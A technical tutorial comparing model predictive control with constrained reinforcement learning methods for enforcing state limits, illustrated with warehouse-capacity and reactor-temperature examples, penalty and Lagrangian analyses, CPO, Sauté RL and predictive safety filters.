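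| Horizon | Orders for A on days 1 and 2 | Stock after day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 100, 100 | 140 | 180 | 220 | 260 |
| Three days | 80, 60 | 140 | 180 | 200 | 200 |

With a one-day horizon, the problem becomes infeasible on the morning of day 3. With a two-day horizon, the controller would detect the overflow on the morning of day 2, which is still too late because the load for day 3 left on day 1. With a three-day horizon, the first order has to satisfy 180 + x − 60 ≤ 200, so the controller orders 80 units instead of 100 and avoids the overflow.

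The horizon must therefore be at least as long as the lead time. For goods that spend eight weeks at sea, the controller must predict stock eight weeks ahead, which requires a demand forecast for the same period. With a shorter horizon, the state constraint is still in the program but has no influence on the orders.

### Plans that can always continue

The same difficulty can arise in a reactor, without any deliveries. Suppose the reactor's temperature must not exceed 100 °C, and it is now 92 °C and rising by 4 degrees a minute. The rate of rise falls by 1 degree a minute for each minute the coolant pump is on, and doesn't change while the pump is off.

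If the pump stays off, the temperature after one minute is 96 °C, which is within the limit. A controller that has a one-minute horizon and penalizes coolant use would therefore leave it off. Even if the pump then runs continuously, the next readings are 99 and 101 °C. The mistake was leaving the pump off at 92 °C, when the controller had predicted only acceptable temperatures.

A longer horizon would have revealed the problem, but a terminal set can do the same with less computation. When the temperature T is rising by r degrees a minute and the pump runs from now on, it rises by a further

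(r − 1) + (r − 2) + … + 1 = r(r − 1)/2

degrees before it levels off. The controller can therefore require its last predicted state to satisfy T + r(r − 1)/2 ≤ 100. Leaving the pump off leads to 96 °C and a rate of 4, which gives 102 and fails. Switching it on leads to 95 °C and a rate of 3, which gives 98 and passes. The controller switches the pump on, and the temperature peaks at 98 °C. A real reactor of this kind is less forgiving, because the reaction releases heat faster as it gets hotter.

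This terminal set is *control invariant*, which means that from every state in it, some permitted action leads to another state in it. Rawlings and colleagues use this property to prove that if the model is exact and MPC has a feasible plan today, it will have one on every later day. This is called *recursive feasibility*. Suppose today's plan respects every limit and ends in the terminal set. The controller applies the first action and the process moves to the predicted state, so the rest of the plan is still valid. Because the set is control invariant, the controller can add a permitted action at the end that keeps the process in the set. Tomorrow's problem therefore has a solution, and the same argument applies on every later day. In the warehouse, the plan of 80, 60 and 60 units leaves 60 and 60 for the following days, and another 60 completes the new plan.

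The leftover plan also helps when computing time is short. Rawlings and colleagues describe a version of MPC that starts from this plan and accepts any feasible plan whose objective value is no worse. The solver can then stop early without violating a constraint, because a plan can satisfy the constraints without being optimal. This matters for nonlinear models, where there may not be enough time to find the best plan.

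A longer horizon lets the controller start from more states because it has more steps to reach the terminal set. A simple terminal set is the single best steady state. For economic MPC, Rawlings and colleagues prove that this choice keeps the long-run average cost no higher than the cost at that steady state. In warehouse A, the best steady state sends 60 units a day to A and 40 to B, at a cost of $180 a day.

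All these proofs assume that the process follows the model. On a real plant, a disturbance can push the state to a point from which no feasible plan exists, and the controller must still choose an input.

### Putting a price on the violation

The usual remedy is a *slack variable* ε, which measures how far the state exceeds its limit. The constraint on the stock becomes

sₖ ≤ 200 + εₖ, with εₖ ≥ 0

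and the cost includes a charge that grows with ε. A solution now always exists, since a large enough ε satisfies any limit. With 180 units in A and two loads of 100 on the road, ε is 20 on the first night and 60 on the second, and the controller still has to decide today's order.

This reformulation replaces a hard constraint with a charge for violating it, so the controller will violate the constraint when doing so saves more than the charge. Suppose the charge is $3 per unit of overflow per night and the horizon is three days. Sending a unit to A today saves $2 but adds a unit of overflow on the third night, so the controller sends nothing to A. At a charge of $1, it would send all 100 units there. Choosing the charge for slack therefore poses the same difficulty as choosing a penalty for an RL reward.

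Whether the controller keeps to the limit also depends on the form of the charge. In the original warehouse with same-day deliveries, a one-day horizon and a charge of $3 per unit, the controller exceeds 200 only when it can't avoid it. If the charge is instead 10 cents times the square of the overflow, the first units of overflow cost almost nothing, and the extra cost of one more unit reaches $2 only at an overflow of 10. The controller would therefore leave A 10 units over its limit every night, even though feasible plans exist.

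Qin and Badgwell report that industrial users were unhappy with soft constraints because every one is violated to some extent, depending on its weight, even though some limits should never be violated. Vendors responded with controllers that rank the constraints. When the constraints cannot all be met, the controller drops the least important ones first, so a plant might sacrifice a preferred purity to keep a vessel below its maximum temperature. Ranking spares the engineer from having to assign a weight to each limit, but someone still has to decide what the controller should do if the most important limit cannot be met.

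Rawlings and colleagues explain that input limits often reflect physical facts, such as a fully open valve, which the equipment enforces anyway. They call state limits "usually desirables", which disturbances may make unachievable, and say that practitioners therefore often soften them. The contrast between MPC with hard limits and RL with penalties is thus less sharp in an operating plant than in a textbook. MPC still has an advantage when its model is good. From the first day of operation, MPC with a large enough penalty per unit of violation plans a violation only when it predicts no way to avoid one. An RL policy has to learn the effect of the penalty from violations during training.

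### Leaving room for error

Another remedy is to leave a margin between the plan and the limit. Suppose A ships between 50 and 70 units a day and the model assumes 60. If the controller plans for a stock of 190 instead of 200, it sends 70 units on a morning when A holds 180. Even if A ships only 50, the stock ends at 200. The margin raises the cost of the best 30-day plan from $5,000 to only $5,020, because A holds 10 fewer units at the end. But a margin below a reactor's maximum temperature may reduce output for as long as the plant runs, so better control was worth money to refineries.

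Lead time makes the margin larger. If today's load arrives on the third day, shipping can fall short by 10 units on each of three days before the controller measures the stock on the third night. The plan then needs a margin of 30 units for that night.

*Robust MPC* sets such margins so that the real state stays within its limit for every disturbance in a stated range. Adding up the worst errors over the whole horizon would be too cautious, because it ignores that the controller will measure the stock again and adjust its orders along the way. With a ten-day horizon, the margin on the last night would be 100 units, half the warehouse. Tube-based methods, which Rawlings and colleagues cover at length, account for these later corrections. They plan a bundle of possible paths around a central one and keep the whole bundle within the limits. In the warehouse with the three-day lead time, the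 corrections can keep the bundle within 30 units of the central path, however long the horizon is.

*Stochastic MPC* uses probabilities instead of a worst case. If every shipping rate between 50 and 70 is equally likely and the days are independent, a margin of about 17 units keeps the stock within capacity on the third night with 95% probability. Requiring the stock to stay within capacity with a set probability is called a chance constraint. Here it leaves 13 more units of space usable than the worst-case margin does, but allows an overflow on up to one night in 20.

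Neither method covers a disturbance that the engineer left out. If a strike stops all shipping, a warehouse that started the day with 180 units and received 70 ends it with 250, which the robust margin was not designed to handle. Industry was also slow to automate the choice of margins. Of the commercial products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed from 1999 onwards, only one tuned itself automatically for the worst case within a stated model error. Users of the others changed the model in simulation to check that the controller still performed well, but even thorough tests usually could not cover every scenario.

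### The case for reinforcement learning

All of this depends on having a usable model. Bloor and colleagues say that building one for a batch process takes a lot of time and money, while model-free RL can learn a policy from interaction alone. According to Reiter and colleagues, engineers use MPC where measurements are scarce and they can describe the process with equations that suit an optimiser, whereas RL succeeds where it can generate large amounts of training data.

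The second condition often requires a simulator, which is also a model. But a simulator only has to produce the next state, so it can include random breakdowns or a rule that lorries wait when two gates are busy, without the smooth equations that many MPC solvers use. RL can learn from such a simulator directly, while an MPC engineer may have to simplify it and then allow for the resulting error.

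MPC also has to finish its computation before the next action is due. A warehouse that decides once a day has enough time, and refineries using linear models have met one-minute deadlines for decades. Large nonlinear models and discrete decisions make the deadline harder to meet. Suppose the day's 100 units travel as one load that cannot be split. With 180 units in A, the load has to go to B, because sending it to A would leave A with 220. Choosing for one day is easy, but a 30-day plan has 2³⁰ possible sequences, more than a billion. Solvers can rule out large groups of sequences without examining each one, but difficult problems can still take too long.

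Rawlings and colleagues show that discrete actions require surprisingly few changes to the theory of MPC, and they consider current solvers good enough for some industrial problems. They also say that companies usually make discrete decisions outside MPC, using rules of thumb. Bloor and colleagues list discrete decisions as a limit of MPC, along with highly nonlinear models and how the problem represents uncertainty.

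Uncertainty is perhaps the strongest argument for RL. If demand can take three values each day, ten days have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible histories, and an MPC problem that lists them all soon becomes too large. Basic MPC avoids this by planning one sequence of actions for one forecast, ignoring what the controller will learn along the way. This works as well as dynamic programming when the process is perfectly predictable. Rawlings and colleagues note that once there are disturbances, the two no longer give the same action, because dynamic programming allows for later reactions. RL trains a policy on many random runs in which it reacts to events, so its estimate of the return includes the value of adjusting later. As an example of this benefit, Bloor and colleagues cite the bioprocess project by Petsagkourakis and co-workers, where the learned policy outperformed a nonlinear MPC because it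 coped better with uncertainty and an inaccurate model.

These are reasons to prefer RL's way of finding a policy, but they don't give RL the state constraints it lacks. Some designs therefore use a separate component to handle constraints. In a framework that Bloor and colleagues describe, an RL policy sets an economic schedule and an MPC controller below it keeps the process within its limits. A safety filter instead checks each action a learned policy chooses before the action reaches the plant.

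## Penalties, multipliers and limits on expected violations

The simplest way to add a state constraint to RL is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the system violates the limit. The learning algorithm stays the same, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty. In the two-warehouse example, the right size depends on how long the run lasts.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the reward includes a charge of 50 cents a day for each unit above A's capacity of 200. As with the rented space, an extra unit saves $2 once and then incurs the charge every day until the run ends on day 30. A unit sent on day 27 breaks even, and one sent on day 28 costs only $1.50. The best policy therefore respects the capacity for 27 days and then sends all 100 units to A on each of the last three. A ends the run 120 units over its limit. The extra units save $240, and the charges come to

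0.50 × (40 + 80 + 120) = $120

so this policy scores $120 better than the best plan within capacity.

On the last day a unit incurs the charge only once, so only a penalty above $2 removes the incentive completely. If the process never ends and γ is 0.97, the threshold is very different. A unit of excess then costs the penalty p every day, and the discounted total is

p + 0.97p + 0.97²p + … = p / 0.03

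which exceeds the $2 saving as soon as p is above 6 cents. A penalty of 50 cents is thus more than eight times what the endless version needs and a quarter of what the 30-day version needs, although the prices and the capacity are the same.

A penalty far above any threshold can greatly increase the number of runs RL needs, because RL estimates returns from noisy samples. If the algorithm could calculate returns exactly, a large penalty would work, since every penalty above $2 leads to the same cost and no overflow. Suppose instead that the penalty is $1,000 and random exploration causes a 40-unit overflow for one day in one run out of 100. Each of those runs loses $40,000, which gives the returns a standard deviation of about $4,000. The choice of warehouse for a day's load is worth at most $200. The algorithm needs some 1,600 runs to estimate an average return to within about $100. With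 a penalty of $3, the same overflows add a standard deviation of only $12, and one run is enough.

A large penalty can also stop the learner from trying anything useful. Sending everything to B never incurs a penalty, so a learner that overfills A a few times early on may settle on using only B, at $300 a day. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) observed something similar in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower safe region. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot maximised its reward but accumulated massive violations, while with a coefficient of 5 it kept violations low but never learned to earn any reward.

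A penalty coefficient that works for one system may also fail for another. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* trained six simulated robots to keep their average motor torque below 25% and tried several fixed coefficients. A coefficient of 0.1 kept four within the limit, but not the swimmer or the humanoid. Raising it to 100 brought the swimmer within the limit but left the humanoid at 30.5%. It also cut the reward of a two-legged walker from 824 to 266.

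### Stating a budget instead of a price

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the violations separate from the reward. It asks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

subject to J_C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

Here c measures the violation at each step, such as the number of units above capacity, and d is the budget, or how much violation is acceptable. The engineer specifies d, and the algorithm sets the penalty weight.

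In the 30-day example without discounting, a budget of 240 excess unit-days gives the same overflow as the 50-cent penalty, because 40 + 80 + 120 = 240. Any penalty between 50 and 67 cents would also produce it. Converting a budget into a penalty is easy here because the problem can be solved by hand. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) points out that a weight has no straightforward relation to the violations of the resulting policy, and that tuning the weights can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself.

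Because J_C discounts future violations, a policy can stay within its budget by postponing them, even though an overheated reactor is just as dangerous later. With γ at 0.99, a violation 500 steps from now counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* addresses this by using the discounted total only to guide the policy's learning. It sets the penalty multiplier by measuring the quantity the engineer wants to limit, such as an average over the whole run.

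### Learning the price during training

Most constrained RL methods start from the Lagrangian, which combines the return and the budget in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ weights violations in the objective and cannot be negative. For a fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so maximising L over policies is ordinary RL with the reward r − λc. This reward has the same form as the one with a fixed penalty, but the algorithm can now adjust λ.

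Training alternates between two updates. The first changes the policy to raise its return under r − λc. The second measures the violations and sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η is a step size. The price rises while violations exceed the budget and falls while they are below it. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* works this way and uses PPO for the policy updates on its robots, a combination that engineers commonly call *PPO-Lagrangian*. The multiplier has to change much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has time to respond to each price.

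The paper proves that training converges to a policy within the limit, though not necessarily the best one. The proof assumes that whenever no small change to the policy would reduce violations, the policy is already within the limit. This is difficult to check for a neural network. With the learned multiplier, torque use ended below the 25% limit on three of the six robots and between 0.2 and 1.7 percentage points above it on the others. The two-legged walker did worse with the learned multiplier than with no penalty. It used 25.2% torque and earned a reward of 592, compared with 24.6% and 3,364 without a penalty.

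The multiplier also reacts only after violations have occurred. In a comparison by Achiam and colleagues, a method of this type kept the four-legged robot roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and violations rose faster than the multiplier could. The untrained policy for warehouse A has the same weakness, since it overflows only once it has learned to prefer the cheaper warehouse. Starting with a high multiplier avoids this problem at first. In two simpler tasks, an initial value of 1,000 kept violations within the limit but could substantially reduce the return.

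If the limit d on expected violations is zero, J_C − d cannot be negative, because violations are never negative, so the update never lowers λ. Each overflow caused by random exploration permanently increases the penalty, which drifts during training towards the very large values that make learning slow.

### When the right price does not give the right policy

Consider a process with one state and one decision per run. Action F earns 10 and causes one violation, action G earns 4 and causes none, and the budget is 0.5 expected violations per run. A policy that chooses F with probability p earns 4 + 6p and causes p violations per run on average. The best p within the budget is 0.5, which earns an average of 7.

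A learner with a multiplier compares 10 − λ for F with 4 for G.

| Multiplier λ | Score of F | Score of G | Choice | Highest value of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | F | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | tie | 7 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | G | 8 |

Below 6, the learner always selects F and exceeds the budget. Above 6, it always selects G and earns 3 less than it could. At exactly 6, all policies tie, as they did at a charge of $2 for the loads that could not be split.

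Suppose the learner starts with λ at 0.5, uses a step size of 2 and always finds the best action for the current λ. Each F raises λ by 1 and each G lowers it by 1. The learner selects F in the first six rounds, causing six violations where the budget allows three on average. After that, λ alternates between 6.5 and 5.5, and the action alternates between G and F. The long-run averages are correct, at 7 reward and 0.5 violations per round. But if an engineer stops training and installs the latest policy, the plant will run either F every time or G every time.

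This is consistent with a theorem by Paternain and colleagues, which states that constrained RL has no duality gap. For any multiplier, the highest value of L (last column of the table) is an upper bound on the return of every policy within the limit. The lowest of these bounds is 7, which is also the return of the best policy within the limit, so the gap is zero. The theorem therefore guarantees that some multiplier gives the correct *value*. At that multiplier, the best policy within the limit maximizes L, but in this example so does every other policy, including the one that always selects F.

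The proof of the theorem relies on mixing policies. Every policy produces a distribution over states and actions, which gives how often each combination occurs, with later steps discounted. Any mixture of two policies' distributions is itself the distribution of some policy. The return and the violations are averages over this distribution, so they mix in the same proportions. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the budget, and a single multiplier does not miss any part of the curve. In the example, F and G are the ends of a straight line and the best policy is its midpoint.

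The theorem has two conditions that matter in practice. The first is that some policy stays strictly below the limit, which is impossible with a budget of zero. In the two-warehouse example, any price above $2 is sufficient anyway, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a price exists.

The theorem also requires policies that can randomise freely. If a controller can only choose F every time or G every time, the best policy within the budget earns 4 while the bound remains at 7. For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues show that the gap is at most proportional to the approximation error divided by 1 − γ, which multiplies the error by 100 when γ is 0.99. They acknowledge that common networks, which output only the mean and sometimes the variance of the action, generally cannot approximate every distribution. For example, such a network can't choose a low coolant flow half the time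 and a high one the other half without also choosing many flows in between.

### Keeping the multiplier after training

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) uses a patrol task to show that such ties also occur in multi-step problems. A robot has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in a third place between them. It cannot stay in this middle place for two steps in a row. Choosing between the two permitted moves with equal probability at each step solves the task, but no weighting of the rewards for the three places makes that policy the only optimal one. If both regions have a low weight, the robot returns to the middle whenever it can. If one has a high enough weight, the robot stays there forever. When all three weights are equal, every policy scores the same.

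The paper argues that such cases should be widespread, because constrained problems often need a policy that randomises, whereas unconstrained problems never do. The right multiplier must make the constrained optimum a best policy for the penalised, unconstrained problem. If that optimum has to randomise, it therefore ties with a policy that doesn't. The difficulty does not arise if only one policy is best at the right multiplier.

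Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep adjusting the multiplier λ while the controller operates. During training, the policy receives λ as an additional input and learns the best response to many values of it. In operation, a simple update raises λ when the system is behind on a requirement and lowers it when the system is ahead, so λ reflects past violations. They prove that the long-run averages then satisfy every limit with probability one, and that the average return is close to the best possible when the step size is small. In a simulated version with four regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

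This suits a limit that applies to an average, such as an annual emissions permit. For a reactor's maximum temperature, it would alternate between a policy that overheats the vessel and one that is too cautious. Another option is to save the policies from training and select one at random for each run, but a program would have to store every policy because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behaviour.

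One can also charge for the average excess over the budget instead of for each violation. In the one-state example, this means maximising

4 + 6p − β · max(0, p − 0.5)

For any β above 6, the maximum is at p = 0.5, so this charge selects the correct mixture. This is consistent with the result on weighted rewards because the charge depends on an average over many runs, which no reward for a single step can represent. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) studies penalties of this type and notes a practical drawback, which is that the algorithm generally has to estimate both the average violation and its gradient from samples. The paper's main method squares the excess. This makes the objective smoother, but in the one-state example it moves the maximum to p = 0.5 + 3/β, or 0.6 when β is 30, so the policy always exceeds the budget slightly.

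### Putting the constraint into the policy update

*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced, solves a small constrained problem at every training update. This resembles MPC, but CPO searches over changes to the policy rather than over actions, and does so only during training.

CPO relies on the *advantage* of an action, which is how much more return the action leads to than the current policy earns on average from the same state. A second advantage, A_C, does the same for violations. From the current policy πₖ, CPO looks for the new policy π that achieves

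max over π of E[ A(s, a) ]

subject to J_C(πₖ) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

The first constraint limits the predicted value of the new policy's expected violations. The second defines a *trust region*, which keeps the new policy close to the old one by limiting D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. D measures the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities. The algorithm takes the states s from runs of the old policy and the actions a from the new one.

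A neural network may have thousands of parameters, so CPO simplifies the problem again. If x is the change in the parameters, it solves

max over x of gᵀx, subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

Here g and b are the gradients of the return and the violations, c is the current violation total minus the budget, and H describes how strongly the parameters affect the policy's behaviour. CPO calculates a new multiplier for each update, so the multiplier doesn't have to build up over successive updates.

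In the one-state example, CPO raises p step by step and stops at 0.5, with no tie to resolve. In Achiam and colleagues' experiments, CPO approximately enforced the limit in every task, while the method with a learned multiplier frequently overcorrected or undercorrected.

#### Where the prediction goes wrong

The straight-line approximation causes some error. Suppose the network calculates p from a parameter θ as 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), a common way to produce a probability. At p = 0.3, the slope is 0.21, so under the approximation a step of about 0.95 in θ would raise p to the limit of 0.5, but the true value is 0.526. CPO can catch this error by checking the constraint estimate again and shortening the step if the estimate exceeds the limit.

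It cannot catch every error, because its data come only from states that the old policy visited. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the predictions match the true quantities in value and gradient at the current policy, but this gives little assurance about policies further away. In an example with no trust region or random noise, the old policy sends 66 units a day to A, so that A holds 180 units after 30 days, and a proposed policy sends 70. The prediction considers each day's change separately, as if the old policy took over again the next day. Four extra units on a single day bring the final stock to only 184, so the predicted overflow is zero. But with 70 units every day, A exceeds its capacity from day 21 and accumulates 550 excess unit-days by day 30.

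The trust region keeps such errors small by allowing only small changes. Achiam and colleagues prove that after an exact solution of the first problem, the expected violations are at most

d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest change in expected future violations that the new policy's choice of action causes in any one state. With δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the second term is 1,400ε. If a step can cost at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.07. The bound also leaves out the straight-line approximation and the sampling error.

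When a bad update takes the policy over its limit on expected violations and no permitted step brings it back, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step solely to reduce violations. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) reports that this recovery is often difficult and may not always work. In *Distributional Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Supply Chain Optimization*, Sabal Bermúdez, del Rio Chanona and Tsay (2023) say that CPO's approximation errors lead it to policies that violate the constraints. They address this by learning a distribution of violations instead of only an average.

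CPO can also leave a margin for these approximation errors. Achiam and colleagues add to each step's cost the probability, predicted by a learned model, of entering an unsafe state soon. In their tests, this almost completely compensated for the errors. The margin is similar to the one in robust MPC, but its size depends on a learned prediction instead of a stated range of disturbances.

### Telling the policy how much budget remains

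The methods so far limit an average over runs. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, aim to keep the total within budget in practically every run. Their method adds the remaining budget z to the state, much like the running total that McMahan and Zhu analysed. Without discounting, z starts at d and falls with each violation:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ

The reward stays the same while z is at least zero and becomes minus infinity once z is negative. Software has to use a large negative number in place of minus infinity. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, so any RL algorithm can solve it.

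Suppose the one-state process makes ten decisions in a run, with a budget of five violations. A policy that chooses between F and G by coin toss earns 70 on average, but exceeds the budget in about 38% of runs. A policy that sees the remaining budget can choose F five times and G five times, earning 70 without exceeding the budget. With one decision per run and a budget of 0.5, Sauté RL would choose G and earn 4, because a single F would exceed the budget. Sootla and colleagues also say that one policy can generalise to different limits, because the budget is an input.

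For a hard limit, the extra state variable adds very little. If the budget is zero, z stays at zero until the first violation and then becomes negative, so it shows only that the run has already failed. It does not indicate that the reactor is approaching its maximum temperature, and training again depends on a very large penalty. Each additional constraint also needs its own budget variable, and Sabal Bermúdez and colleagues warn that the method scales poorly as the number of constraints grows.

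Later work has tried to make this approach less strict. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated violation cost to the state and penalises the reward when the total exceeds the limit. This method handles limits on the expected total, chance constraints, and limits on the average of the worst runs. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies a drawback in one such formulation, by Jiang and co-workers. The formulation applies the entire accumulated cost as a penalty on the single step that crosses the limit, so the critic has to learn a function with a sudden jump.

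*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also tracks past violations in the state, but replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded change to the reward at each step. This makes it possible to prove limits on the total violations and on the reward lost during learning. In exchange, the method is not designed to meet the budget in practically every run.

### What each method guarantees

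The guarantees differ both in what they limit and in when they apply.

| Method | What it limits | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | No stated quantity | No guarantee | Depends on the penalty and on successful learning |
| Learned multiplier | Expected total per run | No guarantee | Within budget if training converges and the assumptions hold |
| Multiplier kept in operation | Long-run average | No guarantee | Average within its limit with probability one, in an endless run |
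| CPO, solved exactly | Expected total per run | Budget plus an error term after each update | Budget plus the same error term |
| Sauté RL | Total in each run | No guarantee | Within budget in practically every run, if learning finds an optimal policy |

None of these guarantees ensures that the next action is safe, whereas a feasible MPC plan does when its model is exact. Researchers disagree about when CPO is safe. Achiam and colleagues claim that it nearly satisfies the constraints at every update, while *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) classes it as safe only at convergence. The second description is closer to what an engineer can rely on, because practical CPO solves its problem only approximately and the error term can be very large.

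The zero-gap result of Paternain and colleagues assumes a single set of dynamics, but engineers often want a policy that stays within its limit even if the model is somewhat wrong. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example where a transition probability can lie anywhere in a range and the policy has to satisfy its limit under the worst value. The duality gap in this example is not zero, so even the best multiplier gives a bound higher than the return that a policy can achieve within the limit. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. The mixing proof does not carry over because different policies can have different worst cases. For a plant with an uncertain model, adjusting the multiplier may therefore not lead to the best policy, even with unlimited data and a perfect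 optimiser.

Vignola and colleagues extend the guarantee to training, but this requires an approximate model of the dynamics and a known bound on its error. Their algorithm draws many versions of the dynamics that fit the data so far, and accepts a policy only if its expected violations stay below a tightened limit in all of them. As data accumulate, the versions become more alike and the algorithm can try more profitable policies. Under these assumptions, the expected total violation stays within the original limit in every training episode with high probability.

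The proof also requires at least one policy that satisfies the limit by some margin under every version of the dynamics that the error bound allows. Vignola and colleagues explain that without such prior knowledge, nobody can certify any policy as safe. The formal guarantee can require many versions, though they found that far fewer were enough in practice. The guarantee covers only the expected total, so a single episode can still exceed the budget.

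## Checking or optimising each action before it is applied

A program can also check each action just before the plant receives it, or use what RL has learned to compute a permitted action. Staying within the limit then depends less on how well the policy has learned from penalties. Four methods do this, each looking further ahead than the last: masking, optimisation over a critic, predictive safety filters, and hierarchies in which RL sets targets for MPC.

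### Masking forbidden choices

Suppose the controller for warehouse A chooses a load from 0 to 100 units in steps of 10. The policy network gives each choice a probability. An *action mask* sets the probability of every forbidden choice to zero and rescales the rest so they add up to one. If A holds 180 units in the morning, the mask removes the loads of 90 and 100, because either would leave more than 200 units after shipping. The policy can't select them even when it explores at random.

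Some masks need no model, such as one that blocks Sunday orders to a supplier that closes on Sundays, or one that stops a warehouse with 30 units in stock from shipping 40. The capacity mask does need a model, because its cap of 260 − s units, where s is the morning's stock, relies on a prediction of how much A will ship. A mask can enforce a limit on states only after someone has translated that limit into a limit on actions.

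Masks work best when a program can list the possible actions. With 20 shops and eleven possible loads for each, there are 11²⁰ combinations (more than 10²⁰), which is too many to list. Whether one shop's load is possible may also depend on what the others receive.

### Optimising over a critic

An optimiser can search such a large set without listing it. Many RL algorithms train a *critic*, a function Q(s, a) that estimates the return that follows from action a in state s. Instead of taking an action from a policy network, the controller can solve

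max over a of Q(s, a), subject to the known limits

Burtea and Tsay do this after the critic is trained. *Deep Policy Iteration with Integer Programming for Inventory Management* (Harsha, Jagmohan and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar optimisation throughout training to decide how much stock to ship between warehouses and shops.

The difficulty is that the critic is a neural network. In a ReLU network, a common type, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant to get a number p, and outputs z = max(0, p). The output is a straight line on either side of p = 0, so one yes-or-no variable per neuron is enough to describe it exactly. Suppose one neuron measures A's overflow, with p = s + a − 260. When A holds 180 units, p equals a − 80 and ranges from −80 to 20. The solver then receives four inequalities:

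z ≥ a − 80

z ≥ 0

z ≤ a − 80 + 80(1 − y)

z ≤ 20y

where y is 0 or 1. With y at 1, they reduce to z = a − 80 and a ≥ 80. With y at 0, they reduce to z = 0 and a ≤ 80. Either way, z is max(0, a − 80). The same translation works for every neuron, with the outputs of one layer as the inputs of the next. The result is a *mixed-integer programme*, an optimisation problem with linear expressions in which some variables must be whole numbers.

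The capacity adds only one constraint, a ≤ 80. Even if the critic has learned nothing about overflow and estimates the return as −300 + 2a, the solver chooses 80 units instead of 100.

A critic with two layers of 64 neurons needs 128 yes-or-no variables. Harsha and colleagues handle uncertain demand by averaging the result over several sampled demands. Each sample needs its own copy of the network, so ten samples would need 1,280 variables. Some of these can be fixed in advance. For example, if A holds only 100 units, the overflow neuron's p is negative for every possible load, so y must be 0.

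Harsha and colleagues keep the network small by training it to estimate the value of the next state instead of each combination of state and action. In a supply chain with 20 sites that can all ship to one another, including the actions would add about 400 inputs. To use this network, the program has to calculate the next state from the stock, the goods in transit, the order and a sampled demand, so an engineer must supply a model of one step. This is much like MPC with a one-step horizon and a learned terminal cost. Their inventory model also lets a warehouse dispose of stock above its capacity at a charge, so an engineer who wanted to forbid overflow would have to add a constraint.

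Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, point out that Q-learning, which trains a critic with the Bellman equation, must also restrict the actions in that equation. Without the restriction, the value of the two-warehouse system on the morning of day 6 was −$2,500 whether A was full or empty. If the equation considers only loads that fit, the value is −$4,500 when A is full and −$4,100 when it is empty, so the 200 units of free space are worth $400, or $2 each.

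### When the goods are still on the road

The cap of 260 − s works because today's load arrives today. If the load arrives on the third day, checking only tonight's stock fails in the same way as MPC with a one-day horizon. Gros and colleagues therefore distinguish between an input that satisfies the limit now and one that leaves the system able to stay within the limit at every later step.

The controller could plan three days ahead, as MPC does, or check whether the order keeps the system in a control invariant set. Let s be A's stock, p the load due today and q the load due tomorrow. If the company stops ordering for A, the stock will be s + p − 60 tonight and s + p + q − 120 tomorrow night. Both are within capacity when

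s + p ≤ 260 and s + p + q ≤ 320

These two conditions define the set, as long as A always has 60 units to ship. From any state in it, the company can prevent an overflow by ordering nothing. From any state outside it, even ordering nothing comes too late. A new order of x units keeps the system in the set if

x ≤ 380 − (s + p + q)

With 100 units in stock and two loads of 100 in transit, the order x can be at most 80. MPC with a three-day horizon also gave an order of 80. Using the set, the controller can make one comparison instead of planning three days ahead.

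This is the largest control invariant set for the warehouse, and a smaller one would forbid some harmless orders. Finding such a set for a reactor is much harder. Goodall (2026) notes in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* that the usual method for general nonlinear systems, Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, scales exponentially with the number of state variables. On a grid with 100 values per variable, three variables give a million cells and six give a trillion.

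### The smallest change that leaves a safe continuation

A *predictive safety filter* looks for a safe continuation only from the current state, so it doesn't need the largest set in advance. When the policy proposes an action â, the filter searches for the sequence a₀, a₁, … , aₙ₋₁ that achieves

min (a₀ − â)²

subject to the same kinds of condition as in MPC, including a terminal set for the last state. The plant receives a₀. The later actions only show that a safe continuation exists, and the controller may never use them.

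Suppose deliveries arrive on the same day again, A holds 180 units and the policy proposes to send it 100. A would then hold 220 units tonight, so the filter reduces the load to 80 and the other 20 units go to B. If the policy proposes 50, the filter changes nothing. The filter's objective contains no prices because the policy has already accounted for them, so the horizon only has to be long enough to reach the terminal set, even if the decision affects finances for months.

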